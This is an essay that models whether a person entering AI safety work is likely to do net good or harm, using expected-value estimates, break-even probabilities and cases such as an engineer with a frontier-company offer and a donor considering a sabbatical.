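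Hazem's estimate uses the commenter's approach. It starts with a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe and assumes that each doubling of research effort cuts that risk by 5%. A student who graduates in 2029 would have about 3.6 working years before AGI arrives. Because new researchers produce less than experienced ones, Hazem counts these as 1.7 years of average work. The field's total is about 15,000 such years, so the student would add roughly 0.016% of a doubling and reduce the risk by about 0.0008% of its original size. Hazem then assumes that only 30% of the student's work wouldn't have happened otherwise, and that about 90 billion lives are at stake, nearly all of them in the future.

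Hazem estimates that the whole career is worth $13.6 million in donations, assuming a charity can save a life for $4,000. He then adjusts for the chance that AI makes the donations pointless and spreads the total over 3.6 years to get $5.1 million a year. But the inputs he lists multiply out to about 1,700 lives, or $6.6 million, about half of the $13.6 million. Either the calculator includes a step that the write-up omits or there is another mistake.

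The 0.75% figure is one of the two errors Hazem acknowledged in May 2026. Samotsvety's actual 2022 estimate was 25%, which would multiply the result by about 33. A member of the group said this strengthened the case for safety work, which is true if the work helps on average. If it does harm on average, the correction makes the estimated harm about 33 times larger.

Hazem's figure of $1 million a year, which assumes a 3% risk reduction per doubling, also looks wrong, because three-fifths of $5.1 million is $3.1 million. Even if Hazem had also used the post's lowest risk estimate, 0.38%, the answer would be about $1.5 million.

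When Michael Dickens objected that the model left out harm, Hazem suggested assuming a 90% chance that research cuts the risk by 10% per doubling and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The average is an 8% cut, as in the table's last row. Dickens wasn't sure this was the right fix. He would tell people not to start a career in AI safety until they could explain why past safety work had done harm and how they would avoid repeating it. That is a lot to ask of someone who doubts that past work did harm, but an explanation would at least give her a reason to choose one value of *q* over another.

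### A model that includes harm

The model Rethink Priorities released in 2023 compares projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes. It runs many simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. In each one, the model randomly determines whether a project works, does nothing or backfires, so in some simulations a project to reduce the risk from AI causes an extinction that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

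According to users, the default chance of no effect is 96.4% for a small AI project and 97.3% for one costing at least $8 billion, with the same 70 to 30 split between good and bad effects. One reader asked why spending more should make an effect less likely. Rethink Priorities agreed with the reasoning and said it would probably change some of these settings.

With a 70 to 30 split between benefit and harm, the average harm has to be more than about 2.3 times as large as the average benefit (0.7/0.3) before the expected value turns negative. The chance of no effect doesn't change this threshold, because it reduces expected benefit and expected harm by the same proportion. One user estimates that the default harm is only 30% as large as the benefit, so it would have to be nearly eight times as large for the expected value to reach zero.

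The apparent wide margin of safety comes from the default settings. Rethink Priorities told users to put "very little trust" in them because its staff had wanted to base them on evidence and expert opinion but had trouble agreeing on the values. In a related analysis of twelve hypothetical projects, the group assumed a positive expected value. The defaults therefore can't show whether safety work does net good.

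Even with fixed settings, the answer is unstable. When Rethink Priorities counted effects far into the future, it found that the expected value of preventing extinction was positive in some sets of 150,000 simulations and negative in others. The estimate became stable only with billions of simulations. To see why, suppose a project decides whether humanity survives in one simulation out of 50,000. A set of 150,000 then has about three simulations that matter. If each is 70% likely to be good, there is still a 22% chance that at least two of the three are bad, and the project will look harmful.

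A person gets only one outcome, while the model's estimate averages over many simulations. Someone who ran the default settings for the $8 billion project found that it saved the equivalent of 154 years of healthy life per $1,000 on average, but had no effect in more than 99.6% of simulations. Its score ranged from 154 down to −56, depending on the attitude to risk.

These attitudes matter because a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people has the same expected value as saving 10 for certain, yet many people would rather save the 10. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* considers someone who would take the gamble only if the chance were at least 3%. In one of its models, that person shouldn't fund any of the extinction-prevention projects it examined, and even someone less cautious would find the riskier projects worse than doing nothing. Rethink Priorities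 reports that about a third of the risk-averse people in an informal Twitter poll wanted a chance above 5%.

Those results are for people who dislike the thought that their own effort might achieve nothing or do harm. Someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes for the world will instead give extra weight to extinction, and Rethink Priorities found that this can make the same projects look better. If the engineer turns the job down because she couldn't bear to have made things worse, her concern is partly about her own record.

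In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a newer model for dividing donations among charitable funds. It scores each fund over six periods, the last starting 500 years from now, and under eight attitudes to risk, some of which give extra weight to avoiding harm. Users can also ignore a period's effects if they think any guess about whether those effects are good or bad would be arbitrary.

The engineer still couldn't learn much about her own case from the new model. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains that the model doesn't cover efforts to bring more people into a field. The model assumes that projects become less effective as they receive more money, but doesn't distinguish projects that become more likely to fail from those more likely to backfire. It also doesn't work well for cases where one group's blunder damages another group's work, a problem Rethink Priorities thinks may be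 most relevant to AI.

### One entrant from start to finish

The engineer can do a simpler calculation of her own. Let 100 points be the value of a year's work by an average safety researcher, assuming the work is certain to help and nobody else would have done it. Suppose she is at the 90th percentile of safety researchers and half the variation in output is luck. Under the log-normal model of research output, she can expect to produce 1.9 times the average, or 190 points a year.

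Hazem guesses that 30% of that wouldn't have happened without her, which leaves 57 points. If *q* is 60% and harm is as large as benefit, the expected value is a fifth of that, or 11.4 points. If staying in her old job and donating part of her salary to global health is worth 5 points, her expected net impact is +6.4 points a year. Over five years, that is about as much good as an average researcher does in four months of work that is sure to help and that nobody else would do.

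The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Starting value | Low case | Net impact | High case | Net impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity, relative to average | 1.9 | 0.8 (50th percentile) | −0.2 | 4.0 (99th percentile) | +19.0 |
| Share of work that is additional | 30% | 10% | −1.2 | 60% | +17.8 |
| Chance that an effect is good | 60% | 51% | −3.9 | 90% | +40.6 |
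| Value of the alternative, in points | 5 | 0 | +11.4 | 20 | −8.6 |

The estimate depends most on *q*, the chance that an effect is good. Raising *q* from 51% to 90% multiplies her expected effect, before accounting for the alternative, by 40, while going from the median researcher to the 99th percentile multiplies it by five. These ranges are a matter of choice, but people who know the field well disagree about *q* by roughly this much. At her starting point, raising *q* from 60% to 65% would be worth as much as becoming 50% more productive.

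She also needs a *q* of more than 50%, because she has something useful to do instead, and with these numbers she breaks even at 54%. If only 10% of her work is additional, she needs 63%. This changes if she would otherwise donate to AI safety organisations, since their work may backfire for the same reasons as hers. A low *q* then makes both options less attractive, and the choice between working and giving depends mostly on how many researchers her donations could pay for.

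Applying the 30% to harm as well as benefit assumes that the runner-up would make much the same mistakes. That is reasonable if the danger lies in the team's agenda, which the runner-up would have worked on too, but not if it lies in her own habits, such as overselling results. Suppose the runner-up would do 70% as much good as she would and no harm at all. Her additional benefit is 190 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 34 points, but her harm is the full 190 × 0.4 = 76. She would leave the world about 42 points a year worse off before counting her alternative, and *q* would have to reach 77% for her benefit to match her harm. Most runners-up have bad habits of their own, so the share of the harm that she adds is probably between 30% and 100%.

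### When harm has the heavier tail

So far, harm and benefit have had the same average size. Suppose instead that both follow log-normal distributions with the same median, so a typical harm is as large as a typical benefit. Benefit keeps a spread of σ = 1, while harm has a wider spread. The average of a log-normal distribution is e^(σ²/2) times its median, so the wider spread raises the average harm without changing the typical harm.

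| Spread of harm (σ) | Average harm, relative to average benefit | Engineer's net impact at *q* = 60% | *q* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | +6.4 | 54% |
| 1.5 | 1.9 | −13.4 | 68% |
| 2 | 4.5 | −73.0 | 83% |

A moderately wider spread would turn her result negative, and she would struggle to detect it from the field's history. With σ = 2, the largest 2.3% of harmful projects account for half of the expected harm. If 40% of projects do harm, these make up about one in 110 of all projects. Someone who carefully reviewed 50 past projects would have a 63% chance of finding none of them and could easily conclude that the harms were modest.

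The assumption could just as well be reversed. If benefits have the spread of 1.5 and harms the spread of 1, the engineer's work does net good, before counting her alternative, whenever *q* is above 35%. A low risk from AI would be one reason to expect more room for harm. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, nobody can lower it by more than 10 percentage points, but it could rise by 90. If the chance is 90%, there is more room for benefit. One engineer is unlikely to get near either limit, so this argument applies better to governments or whole companies than to her.

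Harm can also outweigh benefit if it tends to happen where more is at stake, even if it is no larger than the benefit in any given situation. Rethink Priorities warns that its model draws each input independently, and that projects' expected value could be "massively negative" if they were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would spread quickly through space. For instance, suppose two futures are equally likely, but one has 100 times as much at stake. A project has a 90% chance of helping in the smaller future and a 45% chance in the larger one, and otherwise does equal harm. Its average chance of helping is 67.5%, but its expected value is 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = −4.6, where 1 is the benefit of helping in the smaller future.

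### What the numbers can support

Nobody has measured the size of the harms, how much a doubling of research reduces the risk, or *q*. Hazem couldn't find a measurement of the 30% either, and doubted that anyone could make one. The engineer's +6.4 and Hazem's $5.1 million are therefore not estimates of impact in the way that a charity's cost per life saved is.

Her break-even point of 54% is more useful, because she only has to judge whether *q* is above or below it. If she thinks any value from 65% to 90% is reasonable, the job looks better than her alternative, as long as the harms aren't much larger than the benefits and her other inputs are about right. If her range is 45% to 60%, it includes the break-even point, and more arithmetic won't settle which option is better.

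She should be more suspicious of a high estimate for safety work than of one for a charity with measured results. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* shows that when people rank threats by uncertain estimates, those with the largest errors tend to rank higher than they should. In its example, evaluators overestimate a threat by a factor of eight. Lowering her estimate of the benefit to allow for such errors raises the *q* she needs, but it isn't by itself a reason to think the work does harm.

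*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* draws a similar lesson. It argues that we don't know how effective the work is, not that the work is bad, and it recommends spreading effort over several causes. A community can do this by sending people into different fields. The engineer has only one career, so the paper suggests earning to give or work that supports several causes at once. If she earned to give, she could divide her donations between AI safety and global health. She would then lose less if she were wrong about *q*, but she would also give up most of the gain if *q* turned out to be 90%.

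## Criteria for deciding whether and how to enter

The engineer would limit her losses if she is wrong about *q* by dividing her donations. She can also try to raise *q*. How much she can raise it depends on three decisions that people often treat as one: whether to try for a safety job, which role to take, and how to behave in it.

| Possible harm | Decision it mostly depends on | What she could do |
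|---|---|---|
| Losing savings and donations in a failed attempt | Whether and how to try | Apply before resigning |
| Taking a post from someone better | Which role to take | Ask who else would do the work |
| Making dangerous AI easier to sell | Which role to take | Turn down work that mainly improves a product |
| Giving false assurance | Role and behaviour | Ask outsiders to attack her test |
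| Spreading a mistaken opinion | How to behave | Say how sure she is |
| Releasing a dangerous finding | How to behave | Ask others before publishing |

Most of the harms she can control therefore come after the decision to enter. Karnofsky takes a similar view in *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, on his blog Cold Takes. He writes that how much good people do, from none to an enormous amount, depends on which job they choose, how good they are at it and how good their judgement is. He thinks it's bad to rush into a job that is a mediocre fit, and better to build skills outside AI while waiting for a great one. The only extra protection she would get from staying out permanently, rather than choosing a role carefully, is against contributing to a field whose whole strategy turns out to be wrong.

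### Testing the criteria

80,000 Hours recommends dropping an option that could do serious harm when a comparable option couldn't. Serious harm here means setting back the field, which is much worse than failing. Suppose a risky project would do either 10 units of good or 8 of harm, while a safe one would reliably do 2 units of good. If the engineer gives the risky project a 60% chance of success, its expected value is +2.8, which is higher than the safe project's. But the risky project needs about a 56% chance just to match the safe one, so if her estimate is five points too high, which it could easily be, the safe project is better.

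This criterion protects her from her optimism, but it can also block valuable work. If the safe project were worth only 0.2, it wouldn't be comparable, and choosing it would give up nearly all the expected good. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the options with the most upside often have the biggest downsides. Someone who rejected every risky option without considering the alternatives would never work on AI policy.

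For projects that one person could start alone, 80,000 Hours suggests asking other informed people and stopping if a significant minority think the project would do significant harm. This is a remedy for the unilateralist's curse. People who merely think the project is useless don't count towards that minority, because someone will think that about any project.

The exact wording makes a large difference. In the example of the curse, ten people judge a project that is either harmful (worth −1) or good (worth +1). Suppose that three objections are enough to stop it.

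| Rule | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project stops |
|---|---|---|
| A majority must favour it | 0.2% | 1% |
| Three people think it does any harm | Almost never | 20% |
| Three people put its value below −1 | 5% | 0.1% |

If any negative estimate counts as an objection, the rule stops a fifth of good projects and prevents almost no more harm than a majority vote would. If only strongly negative estimates count, it stops hardly any good projects but lets through one harmful project in twenty. She should therefore ask people both whether they expect harm and how much.

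Real disagreements about AI safety are harder to handle because they don't come only from random error. Karnofsky warns that whatever people do about AI risk, someone will almost certainly think it useless or harmful. People who want to slow AI down and people who want to help a careful company win the race often consider each other's work harmful. If the engineer applied the criterion to whole careers, she could hardly take any job. It works better for a single act, such as publishing a dangerous finding. When people object to a job, she should find out whether they know something specific about the team.

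80,000 Hours also recommends working in a field for at least one to three years before leading a high-stakes project, ideally at an organisation that can supervise newcomers. A supervisor may notice that a result is too sensitive to publish, or remember why an earlier attempt failed. But Hazem's student has 3.6 working years before AGI, so three years under supervision would leave only about seven months to lead anything. Supervised work can be useful in itself, but a strict three-year rule makes little sense for someone who expects AGI that soon. 80,000 Hours allows exceptions in emergencies such as COVID-19. It also thinks people who already have the training and contacts should take on risky projects that others should avoid.

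Once the engineer no longer has a supervisor, her influence could grow faster than her judgement. 80,000 Hours advises people to seek more vetting as the stakes rise, so someone pushing for a major change in government policy needs much more than someone running a few university events. The vetting is meant to stop people from leading others in a bad direction. Success makes the problem worse, because colleagues become less willing to tell a successful person that she is wrong. It's more practical for the engineer to give someone else, such as a co-founder or a board, the power to stop her than to wait until everyone agrees that her judgement is good, which might never happen.

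Reversible steps are safer than irreversible ones, all else being equal. A media campaign that gives millions of people their first impression of a risk is hard to undo, and so is hiring thirty people. 80,000 Hours prefers reversible steps because it hopes to keep early mistakes from becoming permanent. It thinks people are more likely to overestimate the value of growing quickly than to underestimate it. However, delay can be irreversible too, since advice that arrives after a legislature votes can't affect the vote.

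Michael Dickens would require newcomers to explain how past safety work did harm and how theirs will avoid it. This could prevent people from unknowingly repeating work that mainly helped companies sell AI. But it would also exclude someone who thinks, perhaps correctly, that RLHF did more good than harm, and a fluent person could give an excellent explanation and then ignore it. A better test is whether newcomers can say what would make them stop. For example, a newcomer might decide to leave a project if the product team adopts her method but nobody can show that it will work on stronger models.

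Karnofsky suggests that she work out how her own research could help and how it could fail, and perhaps set aside a day every few months to reconsider it. His version doesn't require her to believe that past work did harm.

### Cheap tests of fit

People who, unlike the engineer, don't yet have an offer can learn a lot about their prospects by applying before they resign. Suppose a candidate thinks she is equally likely to be strong, with a 20% chance of success per application, or weak, with a 2% chance. After six rejections, the probability that she is strong falls from 50% to 23%, and her chance of succeeding next time falls from 11% to 6%. She can learn this by applying in her free time in the evenings, whereas resigning first could cost her months of salary.

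Some funders offer grants to people who are changing careers, and a refusal is also evidence about whether an applicant would be good at the work. Suppose an applicant thinks there is a 30% chance that she would be good at safety work, and the funder supports 60% of good candidates and 15% of the others. A refusal should lower her estimate to 17%, while a grant should raise it to 63%. But if the funder has much less money and supports only 10% of good candidates and 2.5% of the others, a refusal lowers her estimate only to 28%, while a grant still raises it to 63%. A rejection from a programme as selective as MATS is therefore weak evidence that someone should give up.

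A newcomer can also try the work itself. Madeleine L (2026), in *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, sums up the advice she collected, mostly at a conference in Oxford, as "Do things. Ideally with other people." Working with others helps because newcomers need to find out quickly which of their views are wrong. Reproducing a published result with a friend would test a newcomer's technical skill. If the newcomer also writes down what she expects before each experiment, she will learn a little about her judgement.

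Someone considering spending her own money on an attempt to enter the field should first compare it with donating the same amount. The $25,000 cost of a six-month sabbatical would cover most of what MATS spends on a fellow's stipend and computing. MATS chooses its fellows from many applicants. An extra donation would probably fund the weakest fellow it accepts, but even that person has passed some screening, which she has not. The sabbatical is the better use of the money only if she has good reason, such as rare experience, to think she would do better than that fellow.

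The choice of charity also matters. One commenter on Hazem's estimate thought that, on the same assumptions, far less than $1 million a year given to AI safety would do as much good as the $5.1 million given to global health.

### How much to mind doing harm

The engineer's break-even point of 54% assumes that a unit of harm is exactly as bad as a unit of benefit is good. Some people mind making things worse more than they mind failing to improve them. Suppose she gives harm *k* times as much weight as benefit, and the two are equally large. Her work is then worth doing, before she considers any alternative, if *q* is greater than *k*(1 − *q*), which means

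*q* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

| Weight on harm (*k*) | *q* needed with no alternative | *q* needed with her alternative, worth 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 54% |
| 2 | 67% | 70% |
| 3 | 75% | 77% |
| 5 | 83% | 85% |

If she thinks *q* is 60%, she should take the job if she maximises expected value and decline it if she counts harm double.

The case for maximising expected value is that the people affected presumably don't care who caused their good or bad luck. Suppose that if someone does nothing, the world is equally likely to be worth 20 or 0. If she acts, she will make the good outcome worse by 20 and the bad one better by 21, so the world is equally likely to be worth 0 or 21, which is clearly an improvement. But she has a 50% chance of doing a lot of harm, so if she counts harm double, she will refuse, which keeps her own record clean but leaves everyone else with worse prospects.

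There are also good reasons to give harm extra weight. Most people think injuring a stranger is worse than failing to help one. The people who would suffer from an AI catastrophe haven't agreed to the risk, and Carlsmith thinks no private company should be able to impose it on everyone. Extra weight on harm can also correct for wishful thinking, since the benefits of a project are usually easier to see than the ways it might backfire. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak argues that avoiding risk, or disliking unknown probabilities, can be a good reason to divide money between charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one.

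However, someone who is very averse to doing harm may end up doing nothing. *Better difference-making views* suggests that almost every project effective altruists support could backfire in important and predictable ways. It also describes a problem with unpredictable effects. If acting and not acting are equally likely to set off a tornado, someone who maximises expected value can ignore that risk, but someone who gives harm extra weight will worry more about the tornado she might cause than the one she might prevent.

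The engineer's answer also depends on what she counts as doing nothing. Today she might see joining the safety team as the risky choice, but after a year there, she might see leaving that way. It seems reasonable to give extra weight to harms she can foresee, such as a safety test that might give false assurance, but not to harms that nobody could foresee.

### Who listens to warnings

80,000 Hours expects that cautious people, who least need its advice on accidental harm, will be the most likely to take it seriously. If so, even an accurate warning can make things worse.

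Suppose 50 careful people and 50 careless people are about to enter the field. Each careful person has a net impact of +1 and each careless person has one of −0.5, so their total is +25. A warning then deters 40 of the careful people and 5 of the careless ones. The total becomes

10 × 1 − 45 × 0.5 = −12.5.

In this example, a warning helps only if it deters more than two careless people for every careful one. If employers filled the 40 empty posts with careless people, the total would fall by another 20.

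Advice about how to behave can raise the total without keeping anyone out. If all 100 people enter and 5 of the careless ones become careful, the total rises to +32.5. Screening can also work, because it doesn't rely on careless people to recognise themselves. If employers turned away half of the careless applicants and a tenth of the careful ones, the total would also be +32.5.

Nobody has measured how warnings about AI safety work affect different people, so the effect could be much smaller than in the example, where 40 of the 45 people who stay out are careful. Still, if the engineer wants to withdraw only because a general warning frightened her, she may well be someone the field should want. A specific objection to her project deserves much more weight than a general warning.

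### An engineer with an offer from an AI company

Suppose the engineer's offer is from a company that builds frontier models. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) recommends avoiding most jobs at such companies unless the applicant has great confidence in the company, because the main effect of these jobs is to make the company more successful and speed up AI. But 80,000 Hours thinks some jobs in safety research, security and release policy are among the most useful anywhere. It has also heard of companies encouraging people who applied for risk-reducing roles to try out for other ones, so the engineer should ask what the team produced last year and who used it.

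Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that turning down an alignment job would achieve nothing, because an equally talented engineer would take it, wouldn't care about existential risk, and would focus on getting the current model released. A commenter replied that if the replacement would do the job just as well, an engineer worried about existential risk would be free to do something else. The commenter also doubted that replacements are so good, because such roles sometimes go unfilled or go to clearly weaker candidates. Halberstadt's advice is mainly for people who would otherwise work outside AI safety, and he tells anyone with a more useful safety job to keep it.

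Halberstadt also concedes that his argument seems to justify taking a job that makes frontier models more capable, which he thinks is a mistake. 80,000 Hours considers replaceability a weak excuse for harmful work. The job offer suggests that the engineer would do the work better than the runner-up, which would increase the harm if the work is harmful. She therefore has to judge whether the work itself is good.

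If she could do similar work at METR or the UK AI Security Institute, the criterion about large downsides favours going there. But the company may offer better access to powerful models and computing, so the two jobs might not be comparable.

Before accepting a job, a candidate should decide what would make her leave. Carlsmith did this when he joined Anthropic. He and the company agreed that he could write publicly without its approval, except about his work there. He would consider it a strong reason to leave if he couldn't write as much as he wanted. He also planned to arrange his finances so he could comfortably resign or see his Anthropic shares lose value. He thinks the technology the company is building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, so his reason for joining wasn't that he thought the company was safe.

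Halberstadt suggests that people in her position state their red lines publicly, so that friends can hold them to account. Hers might be a transfer to work that speeds up training, or her manager releasing a model after it fails her test. She should choose at least one friend with no ties to the industry. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies, and her friends in it may find it hard to tell her to resign. Leaving will also be harder if she gets used to the salary or would lose shares by going.

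Leaving an AI company can be valuable. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought public attention to AI safety. Some people leave and use their experience elsewhere, such as Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, an example given in 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* It also says that OpenAI employees who stayed and raised concerns about the company's political activities won clarifications and commitments. Most resignations attract much less attention than Coxon's, so the chance to resign publicly is a poor reason to join.

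She should probably accept if the research would be worth doing even if it didn't help sell the product, somebody with good judgement is choosing the projects, and she has no comparable offer elsewhere. If her main task would be to produce a test the company needs to pass before a release, she should first make sure outsiders will be able to examine the test.

### A persuasive writer with little technical knowledge

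A gifted communicator could have more influence than an engineer. Wiblin (2026) writes in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but don't yet consider it extremely important. He thinks politicians fear public opinion, and that the public could collectively have even more effect than the AI companies. If he is right, a writer who makes people care more could do a great deal of good, or a great deal of harm if they come to care about the wrong thing.

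The criteria about supervision and influence matter most for this writer. He could start at an organisation where researchers check his drafts, and launch his own campaign later. If an important vote is close, waiting a year could waste his talent, but he could still help with a message experts have already checked. He should be more careful about writing for an AI company. 80,000 Hours guesses that security work does good even at an irresponsible company, but that communications work doesn't.

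He can test himself in a few weeks by writing explanations of three research papers, asking the researchers to mark every error, and then asking twenty ordinary readers what they learned. If the researchers find no errors but eight readers believe something false, his framing is misleading. If the researchers keep finding serious errors, he should learn more or work with a technical co-author before he looks for a larger audience.

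### A donor considering a sabbatical

Mid-career donors have the most to lose from trying to enter AI safety work. Alice, the software engineer considering six months off to look for a safety job, is unlikely to do much direct harm in that time. Her main risk is that her charities lose donations and nobody benefits from her search.

She may not need to take an unpaid sabbatical. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programmes that accept outsiders and pay them, cover their costs or charge nothing. Several are specifically for people changing careers, and most don't require a PhD or machine learning publications. Application windows are short, and many winter programmes had closed by October, so she should check the dates before she resigns.

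Alice might also consider information security, which includes keeping powerful models from being stolen. Karnofsky finds it plausible that one more good person there would help as much as one more in alignment research. He thinks security is easier to enter because newcomers can learn from the many security experts who don't work on AI.

For now, Alice could keep working and donating while she sends six applications over the next few months and applies for a funded programme and a transition grant. If she gets an offer, she can compare a specific job with her current one. If she gets nothing, she will have lost some evenings but won't have reduced her donations.
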